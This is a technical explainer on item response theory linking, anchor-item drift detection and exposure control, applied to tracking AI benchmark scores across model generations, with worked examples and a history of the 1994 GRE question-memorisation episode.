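Three anchors were enough to recover the average gain when the Rasch model held exactly. Recovery was worse when the items' discriminations varied moderately, and Fischer and colleagues concluded that anchors should then make up more than the customary 20% of a test.

A company that recalibrates every month needs more than one link. Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2025), in *A comparison of linking methods for longitudinal designs with the 2PL model*, simulated three time points to compare Haebara, Stocking–Lord and concurrent calibration with Haberman linking, a regression on the parameters from separate calibrations. Concurrent calibration was the most accurate when the anchors stayed the same. When anchors drifted, Haberman linking did better, and chain linking, which connects each time point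 to the next, generally beat linking all three jointly.

However, error accumulates along a chain of links. If every monthly link had an independent standard error of 0.045, as in the five-anchor example, the standard error after twelve links would be about 0.16. Linking each month directly to January would avoid this accumulation, but it would keep the same anchors in use all year.

Advice on how many anchor items to use is mostly rules of thumb. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026) reviews recommendations of at least 20 anchors or 20% of the items, along with a 1988 comparison in which 10 anchors worked well and five didn't. Its simulation covers 400 scenarios, with 1,000 runs of each. Tests had 20 to 80 items, of which 5% to 25% were anchors, and between 25 and 1,000 people took them. More anchors and longer tests both improved results, with diminishing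 returns, and each partly made up for a shortage of the other.

Guessing harmed the difficulty estimates more than the choice of linking method did. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of guessing correctly lowered the correlation between true and estimated difficulties by 0.06. This is relevant to multiple-choice benchmarks, where a question with four options gives a 25% chance.

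The same simulation study found samples below 100 inadequate and recommended at least 500 for accurate difficulty estimates. Few companies have results from 500 AI systems. The study's average errors need some caution because a minority of wildly wrong fits probably dominates the average for difficulties, where the root-mean-square error was 8.11 even though the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.

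### Spread and resemblance

Anchors also need to suit both groups. In the Rasch model, the information an item gives about ability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. An anchor that June's systems get right 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as one they get right half the time. Anchors chosen to fit January's systems can therefore become nearly useless if the systems improve quickly, even if nothing has leaked, so some anchors have to be too hard for the systems that take them first.

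Anchor items should also resemble the rest of the test. Suppose half of a benchmark is mathematics and half is medicine, and June's systems are 1 logit better at mathematics but no better at medicine. If all the anchors are mathematics items, the link will show a gain of 1 logit and the medicine items will seem to have become harder. If they are all medicine items, the link will show no gain and the mathematics items will seem to have become easier. No item has changed in either case. A balanced set would give a gain of about half a logit, which at least describes the average of the whole test.

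### Systems as the link

Shared test takers can also link scales, in place of anchor items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* to calibrate benchmarks too large to fit all at once. They split the 5,600 usable items of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion, into 50 subsets and calibrated each one separately on 3,467 models. Every model had answered every item, so they could align the subsets by applying mean-sigma linking to the models' abilities. Human test takers can rarely answer every item because they get tired.

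Li and colleagues linked parts of one benchmark, but stored models could link results from different dates in the same way. This could help where two versions of a test have no items in common. Federiakin suggests linking the two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models through tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and describes these tasks as partly comparable across both versions. But the first version was made up of six datasets, none of them BIG-Bench, so models that have run on both versions look like a more promising link.

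### Growing a suite with fixed anchors

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), applied fixed parameter calibration to AI benchmarks. Their aim was to add datasets to a suite over time without rerunning all the earlier models. They used a multidimensional version of the two-parameter model, in which a system has several abilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\theta} + d_i)$$

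Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a list of abilities, $\mathbf{a}_i$ measures how strongly item $i$ depends on each of them, and $d_i$ is higher for easier items. With several abilities, separate calibrations can differ by a rotation as well as a shift and a stretch. Fixed anchors also determine the rotation, provided the anchors depend on every ability. A suite that began with mathematics alone couldn't fix the scale for an ability that only later datasets measure.

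The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the first dataset, using the answers of a set of reference models.
2. Group items with similar parameters into clusters, and keep the most representative item of each cluster as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its items' parameters with all the earlier anchors held fixed, then choose anchors from it in the same way.
4. Run a new model on the anchors alone, estimate its abilities, and predict its accuracy on the full datasets.

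Habba and colleagues tested this on two suites, the six datasets of the first Hugging Face leaderboard with 395 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. They added the datasets one by one in random order and predicted each test model's accuracy on the newest one. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't build up as the suite grew. Concurrent calibration was about as accurate but required more work with every added dataset.

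They also compared the predicted ranking of the models with the ranking from the full datasets. The table gives the rank correlations for different numbers of anchors per dataset, with a baseline that simply averages a model's results on randomly chosen items:

| Method | Leaderboard, 25 | Leaderboard, 100 | Leaderboard, 200 | MMLU, 10 | MMLU, 25 | MMLU, 50 | MMLU, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
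| Random items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The main result is that fixing the anchors works almost as well as refitting everything. The anchors' advantage over random items is smaller than the headline figures might suggest. It is clearest with few anchors, and on MMLU with 25 or 50 anchors the random items did slightly better. The 0.98 in the last column is less impressive than it looks because some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so 100 anchors are the whole test. Across all 57 subjects, 100 anchors per subject make up about 41% of the items. On the leaderboard suite, 100 anchors were only 1% of HellaSwag and at most 12% of any dataset.

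When Habba and colleagues chose the most discriminating items as anchors instead of using clusters, the error rose substantially because those items covered only a narrow range of difficulty. More discriminating anchors improved the link in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, but that simulation drew discrimination and difficulty independently, so its anchors could be more discriminating without being less spread out in difficulty. In real benchmarks the two can be related, so selecting only for discrimination may reduce the spread of difficulty.

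The method also needs many reference models. On the leaderboard suite, results were unstable with 25 models and reliable only with about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU.

*Growing Pains* tests whether a suite can grow, but not whether its anchors would stay valid if developers trained on them. The experiment represents time by the random order of the datasets, and the models don't get newer from step to step. Developers had no reason to train on the anchors because they didn't know which items would be chosen. In practice, the same few items would decide every model's score for years. Because the method holds their difficulties fixed, any gain from memorising them would count as ability, and new datasets would look harder than they are.

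The experiment couldn't have detected whether any models had memorised test questions, because it judged predictions against each model's accuracy on the full dataset. If leaked questions had inflated that accuracy, a perfect prediction would reproduce the inflated number.

### New items calibrated on old systems

Some systems will eventually be too strong or too weak for all the existing anchors. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation for these cases, which generates new items that the system succeeds on about half the time. They built a separate Rasch scale for each of four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user.

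To build each scale, Wang and colleagues ran a panel of nine open models on a pool of items, 40 times per item. They kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 anchors per behaviour. They estimate a new system's ability from its responses to some of these anchors, holding the anchors' difficulties fixed. If that ability falls outside the panel's range, a search algorithm makes harder or easier items by combining a plain request with devices such as a role-play frame or a length limit. The algorithm looks for about 50 items that the new system passes roughly half the time. The panel then answers these items, and Wang and colleagues estimate their difficulties with the panel's abilities held fixed. Finally, they re-estimate the new system's ability from the old and new items.

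The new items get their place on the scale entirely from nine older models. To see how much the scale depends on any one of them, Wang and colleagues refitted it nine times, leaving out a different model each time. The order of the anchors hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and the estimated ability of the omitted model never moved by more than 0.082 logits. Individual item difficulties were less stable. They typically shifted by about 0.1 logits, but one item in twenty moved by more than 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the behaviour. The typical shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times larger than random variation in the answers would produce, so the difficulties depend partly on which models are in the panel.

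Leaving out one model probably understates this dependence. Three of the nine models belong to the Qwen family and three to the Gemma family, so when one of these is left out, two close relatives remain. Suppose Gemma models are especially easy to fool with role-play. Items that use role-play will then have high difficulties, and a new system from another family that role-play doesn't fool will get a high ability estimate for passing them. Forty answers from each model make its pass rates precise, but the sample is still only nine models.

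The further a new system's ability is from the panel's, the weaker the panel's evidence about items at that system's level. On refusing harmful requests, the panel's abilities range from −0.76 to 1.05, while the final estimate for one new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, was 3.28. Under the Rasch formula, the best panel model would pass an item of that difficulty about 4 times in 40, and the weakest less than once in 40. The estimate of such an item's difficulty therefore depends on a few successes and on the assumption that the Rasch curve still holds so far from the panel.

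The published standard errors don't include this uncertainty, because they treat the item difficulties as known. The estimate for Falcon-H1R-7B from all the anchors was 3.60. Adding the new items lowered it by 0.32, about ten times the reported standard error of 0.030. Wang and colleagues estimated another model's resistance to pressure in two ways. For this model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, they got 2.96 (standard error 0.022) using the new items and all the anchors, and 2.35 (standard error 0.040) using the new items and only the anchors that the adaptive test had picked.

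The system under test also influences which items join the bank. The search keeps items that the system passes about half the time, and for a strong system these can include questions that exploit its peculiar weaknesses. The panel may find such questions easy, which would give them low difficulties, so failing them would lower the strong system's estimate. In the six cases that Wang and colleagues completed, adding the new items raised the estimate from all the anchors three times and lowered it three times, so there is no sign of a consistent bias. But if the company keeps those items for later systems, part of its test will consist of questions selected around one model's weaknesses, with difficulties set by nine other models.

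## Detecting items whose difficulty has changed

Linking assumes that the anchors are as hard in June as they were in January. This assumption fails when there is *item parameter drift*, a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination for test takers of the same ability. Liaw (2012), in *Stability of Item Parameters in Equating Items*, traces the definition to Goldstein, who in 1983 described a differential change in item parameters from one testing occasion to the next. "Differential" means that items change relative to one another, which is the only kind of change most detection methods can find.

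Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, found that item difficulties drifted steadily over ten years of results from the College Board's physics test. The direction of the drift depended on an item's content, in line with changes in what American secondary schools emphasised. They found no sign that the items' discriminations had changed.

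An item's difficulty can also drift because the world has changed. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2013), in *How much item drift is too much?*, imagine a medical exam question about HIV, which would have tested obscure immunology in 1986 but current events by 1992. Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, add security breaches and practice as causes. In a 1976 study that Liaw describes, 6 of 15 items differed significantly in difficulty between forms when only their position had changed. Liaw also reviews evidence that wording, layout and neighbouring items can shift difficulty, and that questions needing a written answer are less stable than multiple-choice ones.

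### Finding the odd one out

The five anchors in the linking example were sound, and they gave a link of 0.8 logits between January and June. If the third anchor leaks and becomes 1 logit easier for June's systems, its June difficulty falls from −0.8 to −1.8:

| Anchor | Difficulty in January | Difficulty in June | January minus June | Displacement | Robust z | Displacement without anchor 3 in the link |
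|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 7.4 | −1.13 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.7 | −0.13 |

The average difference is now 1.0, so one leaked anchor has moved the link by 0.2 and made June's systems look 0.2 logits better than they are.

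*Displacement* is the gap between an anchor's fixed difficulty and the difficulty the new data would give it if the analyst did not fix it. Here it equals the June difficulty plus the link of 1.0, minus the January difficulty. Anchor 3 looks 0.9 logits easier, and the four sound anchors look 0.1 to 0.3 logits harder, although their difficulty has not changed.

Stahl and Muckle (2007), in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, explain why stable items can appear to drift when other items do. The software centres the free estimates, so the displacements must sum to zero, and drift in one direction shifts the displacements of stable items in the other. In their simulations of 81 combinations of test length, sample size and drift, the stable items appeared to become harder whenever all the drifting items became easier. The effect was large enough to look statistically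 significant only when half the items had drifted, which they compare to a serious security breach. They suggest plotting the displacements, since a group of items with almost the same displacement is probably showing the artefact.

The *robust z* statistic avoids part of this problem by using the median, which one odd item barely affects. He (2022), in *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study*, gives the formula, where $D$ is an item's change in difficulty and IQR is the range covered by the middle half of the changes:

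$$z_R = \frac{D - \text{median}(D)}{0.74 \times \text{IQR}(D)}$$

The factor 0.74 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the changes follow a normal distribution. In the table the median is 0.8 and the IQR is 0.2, so anchor 3 gets $1.1/0.148 = 7.4$, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and the sample standard deviation, would be 1.76. With five items it can't exceed 1.79, however far one of them drifts, because the drifting item also inflates the standard deviation.

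The *delta plot* needs no IRT model. The analyst converts each item's pass rate $p$ into a difficulty $\Delta = 13 - 4\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A pass rate of 50% gives 13 and 84% gives 9. The analyst then plots June's values against January's, fits a line through the points and inspects the items furthest from it. Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, tested this method alongside a similar plot of IRT difficulties, and neither did well enough for a strong endorsement. A delta plot can wrongly flag a highly discriminating item as drifting, because that item's pass rate rises faster than those of other items when the test takers improve.

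Liaw used robust z on Washington state's tenth-grade mathematics tests from 1999 to 2004, together with the *signed area* between an item's two curves. Each curve shows the chance of success at each ability in one of the two years being compared. The area between them is positive where one curve lies above the other and negative where it lies below. In the two-parameter model, the total equals the difference in difficulty. If only the discrimination has changed, the curves cross and the positive and negative parts cancel, so the signed area is zero. To detect that kind of drift, an analyst has to add the parts without their signs.

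All these methods compare items with a scale that the drifting items helped set. Analysts therefore often remove the flagged items, link again with the rest, and re-examine every item against the new link, a practice called *purification*. In the last column of the table, removing anchor 3 lowers the link from 1.0 to 0.78, and the other four anchors no longer look harder.

### How much damage drift does

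Under the Rasch model, the error in a link that averages differences is the share of anchors that drifted multiplied by their average drift. *Item Recalibration and Stability* applies the same arithmetic to individual test takers' scores. If two items on a 100-item test drift by 1 logit, an ability estimate moves by about 0.02 logits. The estimate's standard error is at least 0.2 logits, so a little drift is harmless to one person's score.

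A link is more fragile because it usually depends on few items, and its error is the same for every system, so testing more systems doesn't average it away. Adaptive tests add to the problem because they choose items to suit each test taker, and so can give one test taker many items whose difficulty has changed. In simulations reported in *Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* (2025), test takers who received more drifting items appeared to have changed more, and false findings of change depended on where those items lay on the ability scale.

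He describes 0.3 logits as a widely used rule of thumb for flagging an anchor, but O'Neill and colleagues report that two American medical boards use 0.6. At the American Board of Family Medicine, the 0.6 threshold typically flags 10% to 25% of the anchors. At the American Board of Pediatrics, it typically flags 5% to 15% on the largest exams and 10% to 30% on exams with fewer candidates, where some of the flags are probably noise.

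Item difficulties in human tests can still be quite stable. A study by He re-estimated the difficulties of about 9,800 items from MAP Growth, an American school test, at least four years after they were first calibrated. It used an average of about 206,000 test sessions per item. The average change was no more than 0.06 logits in any subject, although one mathematics item became 1.35 logits harder. Robust z flagged 4.2% to 6.9% of the items, depending on the subject.

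That percentage is weaker evidence of stability than the small average changes. Robust z measures each change against the spread of all the others, so with a cut-off of 1.96 it flags about 5% of items whenever the changes follow a normal distribution, whether the typical change is 0.02 logits or 2 logits.

### When the whole anchor set drifts

If all five anchors become 1 logit easier, the differences between January and June are 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.9. The link becomes 1.8, a full logit too high. No displacement exceeds 0.1 and no robust z exceeds 0.7, just as with five sound anchors. The company would report that its June systems were 1.8 logits better than January's when the true gain was 0.8.

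This common drift is the main concern when a system trains on its evaluator's material. A pupil usually hears about only one or a few leaked questions, which stand out against the rest, but a developer who trains a system on the entire anchor set, or on material written to resemble it, can make every anchor easier at once. Rerunning the stored January chatbot wouldn't show the change, because it never trained on the anchors. The only visible sign is that new items look 1 logit harder than they are, but the results would look the same if the writers of those items had set harder questions.

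Purification can make the link less accurate when most of the anchors have drifted. If the first four anchors become 1 logit easier and the fifth is unchanged, the link is 1.6 instead of the correct 0.8. Only the fifth anchor exceeds the 0.6 threshold, because it appears to have become 0.7 logits harder. Removing it raises the link to about 1.8, even further from the correct value.

Outright memorisation is easier to notice, provided that somebody plots June's difficulties against January's. If June's systems had memorised all five anchors and answered each correctly 95% of the time, every anchor would have a June difficulty of about −2.9, whatever its difficulty in January. The changes would range from 1.7 to 4.4 logits, but robust z would flag none of them because changes this scattered have a large IQR. On the plot, however, the points would lie on a flat line, which genuine improvement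 is unlikely to produce. A more even gain, such as one from practice on similar questions, would not produce this pattern.

### Removing drifted anchors or keeping them

Testing agencies often drop flagged anchors from the link. *Remove or Keep* (Chen, 2013) explains why this is disputed. Keeping an anchor that drifted for a reason unrelated to the ability, such as a leak, introduces error into the link. But removing an anchor that became easier because pupils had learned more of what the test measures also introduces error. In the table, the gain is 1.0 logits with anchor 3 and 0.78 without it. If anchor 3 became easier because June's systems acquired the skill it tests, and not because it leaked, removing it hides about a fifth of the improvement.

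Chen simulated two years of a test in which three or eight of the linking items drifted in difficulty by 0.2 or 0.4 logits in either direction. Removing the drifting items improved the ability estimates under concurrent calibration. With fixed parameter calibration or the Stocking–Lord method, the characteristics of the drift made little difference. The drifts were modest, though, and Chen cites other research in which errors built up over several test dates.

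Removing drifted items can also leave an anchor set that no longer resembles the test. Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, simulated a test with only a few partial-credit questions, where dropping a drifted one may leave that type poorly represented among the anchors. Equating was still generally more accurate without the drifted question.

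Sukin combined simulations with a state's science results from grades 4, 8 and 11, where pupils may have had different opportunities to learn the material from one administration to the next. Both supported removing flagged items, provided the anchor set is large and spread over many test forms. Removal made pupils' proficiency classifications more accurate and usually didn't misrepresent their growth. Sukin still warns that removal can mislead when teaching has improved.

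These results favour removing drifting items by default, but they are weaker evidence for real data, where somebody has to decide what caused the drift. In a simulation like Chen's, the researcher changes an item's difficulty and leaves the pupils' ability alone, so the drift is an error by design.

Deciding whether to drop items that have drifted can be difficult, as the science tests of TIMSS, an international comparison of school systems, show. Yalçın and Şahin Kürşad (2026), in *Investigation of item parameter drift of anchor items in TIMSS practices*, examined 30 multiple-choice anchor items that eighth-graders in Korea, Italy and Saudi Arabia answered in 2011, 2015 and 2019. Eight items drifted over time in at least one comparison, and 18 differed between at least one pair of countries. Most of the drift over time was in chemistry questions that asked pupils to apply knowledge. Dropping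 all eight would keep drifting items out of the link between years, but it would also remove more than a quarter of the anchors and much of the chemistry, where teaching may have changed. That would be a serious loss if the aim is to compare science as a whole.

A similar pattern could help an AI developer find out why items have become easier. If the system has learned a skill, most items on that topic should become easier, including new ones, whereas a leak into the training data should mainly help with the leaked items. The developer can also search the training data for the items.

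### Drift in AI benchmarks

Teaching, leaks and practice all have counterparts in AI development. Training data may contain the items, and a new training method can add a skill, such as long calculation, that makes one kind of item much easier than the rest. Benchmarks also change when their maintainers correct the answer key.

An error in the answer key can change an item's measured difficulty more than any leak in the examples above. If 90% of systems give the right answer to an item but the key is wrong, the benchmark might record a pass rate of 10%. For systems of average ability 0, correcting the key moves the item's difficulty from about 2.2 to −2.2. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to find probable labelling errors in seven benchmarks, and 95% of its top 200 candidates were likely mistakes. It notes that later benchmarks inherit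 such errors from the datasets they reuse. The developer can reverse this kind of drift by marking January's stored answers again with the corrected key.

Evaluation practice mostly assumes that items are stable. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) fits item parameters to past runs of an AI agent under continuous development, uses them to choose a small set of questions, and reuses that set for later runs. Federiakin proposes holding the parameters of anchor items constant to track language models over time. Both approaches require checking that the old parameters still apply to the new systems.

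Few published studies calibrate items separately on successive generations of models and test which ones changed in difficulty. More studies compare groups of test takers at one time. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for items that behave differently in different language versions of a benchmark, and *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares chatbots with human learners.

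The closest evidence on model generations comes from asking successive models the same questions many times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the items and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%, although a check against randomly shuffled version labels didn't rule out chance for the Qwen declines.

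Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same mixture in much stronger models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted an item as changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. In all three comparisons between models, on each of three benchmarks, some items improved while others got worse. The same check with shuffled labels produced almost no false changes. These are the results for Omni-MATH hard, a set of olympiad problems, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions:

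| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A Rasch model with fixed difficulties can't produce such a mixture, because a rise in ability raises the chance of success on every item. A shift of 20 percentage points is also large, at least 0.8 logits. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 24% of the olympiad problems changed that much, so a company that picked five olympiad problems at random as anchors would have about a 75% chance of including at least one that had changed that much.

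The marking rule accounts for some of the change. IFBench has a strict marking script and a loose one that allows small formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points below under loose marking. An analyst who saw only the strict marks might conclude that the tasks had become harder for the new model, when most of the decline came from formatting differences.

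However, comparing two models can't show whether an item's difficulty has changed for a whole generation of models or only for one of them. Cacioli's results suggest that model-specific changes are common. The changes between Llama versions had a correlation of only 0.11 with those between Qwen versions, and Llama lost ground in physics while Qwen lost it in law. Such differences partly cancel out when a calibration covers many model families, but not when a company follows a single line of chatbots.

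Larger studies of model generations have other limits. Xu and Wu describe one that covers 18 GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and gives each model a single ability estimate. When it compares two models, the estimated chance of success must change in the same direction on every item, so it can't represent an item that became harder while the others became easier. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open models through three generations on five benchmarks. Total scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, and nearly half of the changes were declines, but total scores can't show which items became harder or easier.

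The most detailed item analysis is Zheng and Yang's *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), though it compares model families instead of generations. They used a broad profile of each model's abilities to predict which items it should get right, then looked for items on which a family such as Llama or Qwen did better or worse than predicted. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences and used it to score models from other developers.

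Discarding the items hardly changed the overall rankings. But on MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 18.5% for a typical random selection of the same length and composition. Three of the other four benchmarks showed a similar excess, while WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, showed none. No family gained consistently. Zheng and Yang don't treat the discarded items as unfair, since a family may do well on them because of a real strength. The choice to remove or keep such items also affects which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

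A direct test of drift between generations would need many systems in each. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ systems. With 30 systems in each generation, the change in one item's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.5 logits, so even a one-logit drop in an anchor's difficulty would barely reach statistical significance. With 200 in each, the standard error would be 0.2.

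## Limiting how much of the test the system sees

Drift tests detect a leaked item only after it has affected someone's score, and with few systems they may not detect it at all. Testing agencies therefore also try to slow leaks by tracking each item's *exposure rate*, the share of test sessions in which it appears, and keeping it low.

### Why adaptive tests wear out their best items

Exposure is a particular problem for computerised adaptive tests. The standard rule, which Hofmann and colleagues also used for language models, picks the unused item that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model, that information is

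$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success at ability $\theta$. The discrimination $a_j$ is squared, so an item with a discrimination of 2 gives 16 times the information of one with 0.5 when both match the test taker's ability, and so the test keeps selecting the same few items. If everyone starts from the same initial estimate, everyone also gets the same first item.

Barrada, Mazuela and Olea (2006), in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, describe two problems with uneven item use. The agency pays for items it never uses, and test takers can share the items that appear often. Studies reviewed in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* found that leaked items become easier and less discriminating. An adaptive test therefore ruins its best items first, and it keeps choosing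 them because their recorded parameters still look good.

### The GRE in 1994

In November 1993, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the admissions test for many American graduate schools. Clients of Kaplan, a test-preparation company, said they had heard that lists of questions were available. To find out how hard it would be to make one, Kaplan had employees each take the test once and remember what they could. In December 1994, Kaplan told ETS that 20 employees had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

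FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* describes how ETS had made this easy. FairTest is critical of standardised testing, and its account draws on depositions from the lawsuit that followed. ETS used a single pool of questions until September 1994 and a second pool for the next three months, even though two of its own test developers had warned a year before the launch that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they remembered. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test taker a substantial advantage.

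ETS suspended the computerised test for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller proportion of students. It also planned more pools and hundreds of extra questions, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported. Kaplan eventually paid ETS $150,000 and agreed not to memorise ETS questions again, according to Viadero's *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (1998).

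The measures didn't stop organised sharing. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes students in China, South Korea and Taiwan posting memorised questions on websites and raising their verbal scores dramatically. The test still reused questions and ran six days a week. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that ETS looked at score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only where people were using the sites. The other countries served as a comparison group, which a benchmark lacks once every developer has read it.

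### Capping an item's exposure

The best-known control is the Sympson–Hetter method of 1985. It separates two events: the selection rule picks an item as the most informative one, and the computer then actually administers it. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give the relation:

$$P(\text{administered}) = P(\text{administered} \mid \text{selected}) \times P(\text{selected})$$

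The agency can't change how informative an item is, but it can set the first factor on the right, which works as a filter. It does so before the test goes live:

1. Choose a maximum exposure rate, say 20%.
2. Simulate thousands of test takers with a typical spread of abilities, and record how often the rule selects each item.
3. Give every item a filter value $k$. An item that the rule selects less often than the maximum gets $k = 1$. Any other gets the maximum divided by its selection rate.
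4. Simulate again with the filters on, and adjust them until no item exceeds the maximum.
5. In the live test, draw a random number between 0 and 1 whenever the rule selects an item. If the number is no larger than $k$, administer the item. Otherwise set it aside for that test taker and consider the next most informative one.

If the rule selects an item in 60% of the first simulated tests, the item's filter is $0.20/0.60 = 0.33$. In the second simulation, the filters block some of the more informative items, so the rule selects this one more often, say in 80% of tests. With the old filter its exposure would be 27%, so the agency lowers the filter to $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$. Of 1,000 live test takers, the rule would then select the item for about 800, and about 200 would see it.

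An exposure cap can't be set below the average exposure rate. A 30-item test drawn from a bank of 250 has an average exposure of 12%, whatever the method, and an agency that capped every item at 12% would have little freedom to adapt the test. An item can also stay under the cap overall while being heavily exposed in one group, as *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* warns. If 15% of all test takers see a hard item and all of them belong to the strongest quarter, 60% of that quarter have seen it. For AI benchmarks, the strongest quarter would be the newest models from a handful of developers, and people care most about those models' scores.

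### Saving the best items for last

The *a-stratified* method, named after the discrimination parameter $a$, controls exposure through the order of the items. The agency sorts the bank by discrimination and divides it into layers. The test draws its first few items from the least discriminating layer, then moves up one layer at a time. Within each layer, it picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

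Early in a test that estimate is poor, and a high-discrimination item gives little information if its difficulty is far from the true ability. When the difficulty matches, an item of discrimination 2 gives four times as much information as an item of discrimination 1. When the difficulty is 2 logits off, the item of discrimination 2 gives about a third less than the other. The method therefore uses low-discrimination items early, when high-discrimination items would help least.

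Stratifying the item bank by discrimination still reduces precision. Suppose a bank contains equal numbers of items with discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. If every item were perfectly matched to the test taker, a 30-item test would have a standard error of 0.18 logits using only items with a discrimination of 2, and 0.28 using ten items from each layer. Real tests lose less precision because their early items are never perfectly matched. In *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Gu, Ling and Qu (2019) note that the original method may use too few of the most discriminating items late in the test, and that drawing more from the upper layers recovers some precision.

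The exposure rate describes one item. *Test overlap* describes what two test takers could tell each other: the share of their items that they have in common. For a test of $L$ items with exposure rates $r_j$, the expected overlap between two test takers drawn at random is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_j r_j^2$$

which is smallest when all the rates are equal. Barrada and colleagues simulated 30-item tests from banks of 250 items and published an index of how uneven the exposure was, from which the overlap follows. Some of their banks had a complication that real ones often share, in that the more discriminating items were also harder, so the layers differed in difficulty. *Blocking* repairs this by grouping items of similar difficulty first and spreading each group over all the layers.

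| Bank | Blocking | Error in ability (logits) | Test overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination unrelated to difficulty | No | 0.289 | 15.5% |
| Discrimination unrelated to difficulty | Yes | 0.290 | 13.9% |
| Discriminating items harder | No | 0.302 | 19.2% |
| Discriminating items harder | Yes | 0.291 | 13.9% |

Blocking brought the overlap close to the minimum possible value of 12% without a noticeable loss of precision, but that result compares versions of one method. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* compared five methods and found a clear trade-off between exposure control and precision, with no method best in every respect.

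Rotating pools is simpler. If an agency has ten pools and picks one at random for each session, a group that memorises a whole pool helps the next test taker only one time in ten. Each pool needs enough good items at every level of ability, and the agency has to link all the pools to one scale. An agency that divided its existing 250 items into ten pools would have 25 in each, too few for a 30-item test.

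### Exposure when the test taker is an AI system

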